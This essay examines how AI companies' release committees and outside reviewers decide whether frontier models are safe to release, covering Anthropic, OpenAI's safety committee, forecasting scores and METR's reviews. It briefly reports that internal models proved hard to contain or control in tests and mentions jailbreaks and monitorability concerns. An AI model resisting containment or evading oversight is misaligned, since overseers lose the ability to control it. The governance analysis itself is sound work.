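In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The company had used the model to find thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected organisations access so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. In June it released a safer version more widely. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

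The model's system card states that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require the restriction, so the case is better evidence about the judgment of Anthropic's leaders than about the company's rules. It isn't publicly known who first proposed the restriction, or whether the board or the LTBT influenced it.

The next decision concerned pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

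The delay will probably have less effect than its length suggests, because smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The pause on releases may matter more, because it has no fixed end date and lasts until the filters are better. Anthropic's leaders will presumably judge when the filters are good enough.

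Amodei's announcement also shows how quickly one executive can start a discretionary pause, since no committee has to convene first. The company's leaders can end such a pause just as easily.

### What employees reportedly think

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

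These employees do not necessarily disagree with their companies' decisions. They were worried about models that neither company had released, and researchers' concerns can lead to a hold, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios did not say how many employees held this view, so they could be a majority or a vocal minority.

The report is more relevant to how a company handles a model it decides not to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A committee that votes only on public releases would have no vote on those models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face attack supports that view.

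### Has a committee changed an outcome?

The table lists the people and bodies known to have taken part in each decision, and any publicly visible effect a committee had.

| Decision | Outcome | Known participants | Visible effect of a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Tested on users without approval | Microsoft | None, because Microsoft bypassed the joint board |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Released, then withdrawn | Unnamed OpenAI staff | None known |
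| OpenAI's open model, 2025 | Delayed twice, then released | Altman, SAG | The SAG agreed that the model was below the High threshold |
| Hacking test, 2026 | Continued until after the attack | OpenAI's incident responders | None known before the attack |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Slowed, then released with conditions | SAG, leadership, SSC | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Not released | Researchers, head of safety systems | Unclear |
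| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Restricted to selected organisations | Anthropic's leadership | None known |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Pretraining delayed | Amodei | None known |

None of these eight cases clearly shows a committee changing what executives would have done. The best evidence comes from testimony about other models. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

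Kolter's testimony is fairly strong evidence that the SSC has affected when OpenAI releases models. He was testifying in court and was in a position to know. The group that published the quotation criticises OpenAI's governance, so it had little reason to make the committee look effective. But OpenAI was defending itself in a case about whether it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and evidence of an active safety committee helped its defence.

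The testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee's influence. It doesn't include the names of the two models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them. The trial took place before OpenAI's August announcement about Astra, so the two requests can't explain that slowdown. It is also unclear how many releases the committee had reviewed. Two requests in ten reviews would suggest a much more demanding committee than two in a hundred.

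The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the SSC asks for a delay only when it expects them to agree or when the launch was likely to slip anyway. A harder test would be a case in which the committee refused a launch date that executives wanted and the company lost something by waiting. No published account describes such a case at any of these companies.

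The many informal delays may be more important than the two formal ones. A committee that can postpone a launch by asking for one more test can influence the decision without voting to stop it. Executives who expect such requests may also run the test beforehand. A list of vetoes would not show this influence, so the SSC could be more effective than its public record suggests. The SAG could be too, since its objections might lead staff to fix a model long before leadership sees a recommendation.

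Reviews that end in approval are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that in 2024 the SSC examined the company's criteria for judging whether o1 was ready to launch and the model's safety evaluation results. The launch went ahead. The committee might have found no problems, or it might have lacked the time or expertise to find them. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff.

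A simple test would be to compare the launch date planned before a review with the actual one, and record what changed in between. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the SSC has used its powers. The company could do this some months after each launch, when the details are less sensitive, and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

### How far a few cases can be trusted

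Release decisions appear to have become more cautious, but better committees are only one possible reason. Microsoft and OpenAI went ahead in 2022 and April 2025, while most of the 2026 decisions ended in a delay, a restriction or a hold. Committees could have contributed to the change, since OpenAI gave its SSC the power to delay releases only in September 2024. However, the models also became much more dangerous over the same period, and the Hugging Face attack frightened people inside the companies. Those events might have made a single executive with no committee more cautious too.

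These cases are also a biased sample because of how they became public. A company has good reason to announce a hold that makes it look responsible, and a release that goes badly tends to attract reporters. Few people hear about a launch that a committee approved correctly, or about a model that a company dropped because it was both risky and unprofitable. The share of holds among the known cases is therefore weak evidence of how often companies hold models back.

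It is also hard to tell which of the holds were right. OpenAI's GPT-2 is a rare case where later evidence helps. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version of this early language model for fear of misuse and released smaller versions first. It published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller ones. The original fear now looks exaggerated, but the staged release had few downsides and let OpenAI learn from the smaller models. No comparable evidence exists for GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview, because the companies changed the models or their safeguards before offering a version to the public.

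Most of these accounts also come from the people who made the decisions. OpenAI volunteered damaging details about GPT-4o and about Astra's monitorability, which makes its accounts more believable. But a company can be candid about a model without disclosing the argument before its release. The most revealing facts about how committees worked came from a former employee, a journalist's interviews and court testimony.

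## How can anyone tell whether a committee is well calibrated?

Knowing who took part in a release decision doesn't show whether the risk estimate behind it was right. Because severe harm is rare, comparing a committee's estimates with what happened could take decades.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a committee releases twenty models and none of them causes a disaster. If each release really carried a 5% risk, the chance of such a record would be 0.95^20, or 36%. If each carried a 10% risk, the chance would still be 12%. More generally, *n* clean releases rule out a risk of *p* at the usual 5% level only when

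*(1 − p)^n < 0.05*

| True risk per release | Chance of 20 clean releases | Clean releases needed to rule out that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 598 |

In the first section's example, where waiting would lose $1 billion of benefit, the highest acceptable risk was 0.5%. A company that released ten models a year would need about 60 years without a disaster to show that it had stayed below that limit. This calculation also assumes that the risk never changes, but a clean record with weaker models is weak evidence about stronger ones.

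A clean record is still some evidence. An outsider who initially thought 0.5% and 5% equally likely should put the chance of the lower figure at 72% after twenty clean releases.

A single disaster can also be hard to interpret. If a committee stated a 1% risk for each of twenty releases, its estimates would imply an 18% chance of at least one disaster, so a single disaster would not prove it wrong. If it had stated 0.1%, the implied chance would be only 2%, and a disaster would be strong evidence of overconfidence, though that evidence would come only after the harm had happened.

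### Models that nobody released

When a committee blocks a model, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have been safe. A committee that blocked every model would have no harmful releases on its record, and nobody could prove that any of those decisions were wrong.

Bail decisions leave the same gap. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty after the outcomes, or labels, that exist only for the cases a decision-maker let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it affects most decisions that screen people in or out.

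Researchers can partly get around this problem because some judges are more lenient than others and courts often assign cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 60 of a similar 100, and 3 of those 60 fail to appear in court. To test a risk formula against the strict judge, a researcher uses it to remove the 30 riskiest people from the lenient judge's 90. If only 2 of the remaining 60 failed to appear, the formula did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) recounts that this method, called contraction, showed that algorithms could outperform some judges.

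Contraction needs hundreds of cases and several deciders, but an AI company has one committee that reviews a few models a year. It might still work for smaller decisions. A company that vets people who want access to a model's restricted hacking functions could assign applications to reviewers at random and see whose approvals led to misuse.

Another approach in that literature assumes that a case would have turned out badly if approved whenever several decision-makers consistently reject it. This would be a poor way to judge release committees. If three panels all blocked a model because they had read the same misleading report, the method would count their shared mistake as a correct decision.

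Models that a company delays and later releases provide a little more evidence. If the company releases the model unchanged, the model's record can be used to test the original fear, although defenders may have used the delay to prepare. If the company has retrained the model or added safeguards, the record is evidence only about the new version. A comparable model from a rival can also provide weak evidence.

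Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal system it called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its Mythos models. Staff can learn from internal use whether an unreleased model misbehaves, but not how well its safeguards would hold up against millions of outside users.

### Forecasts that come due sooner

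Committee members could instead forecast whether certain events will happen within months. Before each release, they would write down the probability that somebody will publish a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards), that the model will be involved in a serious incident, that an outside laboratory will measure a higher score than the company did, or that a safeguard will turn out not to have been working. Questions about test results are especially useful because they can be answered even if the company blocks the release.

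Safeguard failures are a realistic subject for a forecast. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The discovery changed a risk rating the company had already given, according to ai.rud.is's commentary on its report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap covered 133 million chats by contractors, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reviewer who had given such a failure a 2% chance would have gained some evidence about how well calibrated they were.

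Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic does promise to grade its progress openly against its safety goals, but those grades will measure whether it did what it planned, not whether its risk estimates were accurate.

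The usual way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, take the stated probability *f*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions:

*Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²*

where *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table scores two imaginary committee members on five questions about the three months after a release.

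| Question | Happened? | Member A | A's squared error | Member B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a jailbreak | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| A safeguard turns out to have been off | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| An outside test finds a higher hacking score | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
| The company reports a serious incident | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
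| The company withdraws a feature | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | | **0.158** | | **0.182** |

Member A does better overall despite one bad miss. If A had said 10% on the last question instead of 20%, A's average would have been 0.192 and B would have won. Five questions are therefore far too few to rank anyone. But a committee that answered ten questions for each of six releases would have sixty answers in a year.

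Lower scores are better, and members get the lowest expected score by stating what they believe. A member who thinks an event is 20% likely expects to score 0.16 by saying 20%, and 0.183 by saying 5% to please a chief executive.

The Brier score barely separates good forecasts from bad ones at the very small probabilities that matter most for disasters. If an event's true probability is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% expects a score of 0.0099, and one who says 0.1% expects 0.00998, despite understating the risk tenfold. A logarithmic score penalizes that error more, but with so few events no scoring rule would reveal it quickly. Even someone who forecasts jailbreaks well may be bad at judging a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe. The scores would be better at exposing overconfidence about ordinary events, and if a reviewer is overconfident even about those, their estimate of 0.1% deserves little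 trust.

### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence that people can improve at forecasting comes from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training, and had them forecast political and economic events over two years. The training taught them to start with how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. Training and teamwork each improved both calibration and resolution, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

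The researchers also put the most accurate 2% of forecasters from the first year into elite teams, who did even better in the second year. That result reflects both their existing skill and their strong teammates. In a later paper, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate in each of four years.

The value of feedback is harder to isolate because forecasters throughout the tournament could see their scores. Weather forecasters, who learn every day whether it rained, provide indirect evidence. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that these forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Release reviewers get almost no such feedback unless a company creates some.

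The tournament's questions had clear answers within months, and the forecasters couldn't influence the events, whereas release reviewers can. A reviewer who predicts that a safeguard will fail may persuade engineers to fix it, and the forecast then looks wrong because it prompted the fix. To avoid this, members could make their forecasts conditional on the company releasing the model exactly as proposed, and leave a question unscored if the plan changes.

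### METR's checks on Anthropic

An outside reviewer can examine a company's reasoning before any harm occurs. METR, a nonprofit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's estimates of how far AI is automating AI research. Such automation could make every other danger arrive sooner.

In February 2026, an Anthropic report rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D as very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with its conclusion but not with the case for it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and had counted one missing response as a "no" when summarising the answers. METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Judged only by outcomes, Anthropic's assessment would have counted as a success, but a company that reaches the right answer from weak evidence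 may be wrong next time.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that the company reaches if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In its August report, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a rate of 1.97 times normal from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company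 had plausibly crossed its threshold already.

So the public report understated the acceleration, though perhaps not by much. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the report's wording would have led a reader to conclude that the company was safely below a threshold it had almost reached. One such case doesn't show that Anthropic habitually understates risk. Earlier that week the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models.

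METR published its own estimate the same day as the review. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

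Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow research down, and forecasts. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI were redacted. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Sam McCandlish, by then Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

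There are still reasons to trust METR. It took no payment, kept control of its conclusions, and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the result also surprised METR's own team, so the evaluators probably didn't just find what they expected. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, which shows how far off a well-informed expert can be.

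Outside review can also suffer from selective labels. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), which covered another part of the August report. It made no redactions, but if a company can suppress a review, the public can't know whether the reviews it sees are typical. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR still needs Anthropic's permission for access, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

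### Giving two panels the same file

A company can also learn about its judgment without waiting for outcomes by having two panels separately decide whether the same models are safe enough to release. When they disagree, one panel must be wrong, so panels that disagree on 20% of models are wrong at least 10% of the time on average.

Research ethics boards, which decide whether studies on people may go ahead, disagree a good deal. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) submitted one observational study to the boards of 43 US veterans' medical centres. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 demanded a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Some boards may have had local reasons for caution, but the board that exempted the study and the board that rejected it can't both have been right about its risk.

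The machine learning conference NeurIPS ran a cleaner test in 2014, when two committees independently judged the same 166 papers. They disagreed on 26% of them. Each committee accepted a little over a fifth of the papers. Committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%, so the experts were only moderately more consistent than chance.

When two panels rely on the same report, their agreement is much less informative than their disagreement, so it would help if one panel came from outside the company and ran some of its own tests. Each panel should also state its estimate of the risk as a probability, which would show whether they read the evidence differently or only accept different levels of risk. If one estimates the risk at 1% and the other at 10%, the company should find out why before it releases the model.

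Having two panels judge the same few models would not establish how often they disagree. If they disagreed on two models out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A company could get more cases by giving a second panel the files on older models, with the names and later history removed, although its own staff would probably recognise some of them.
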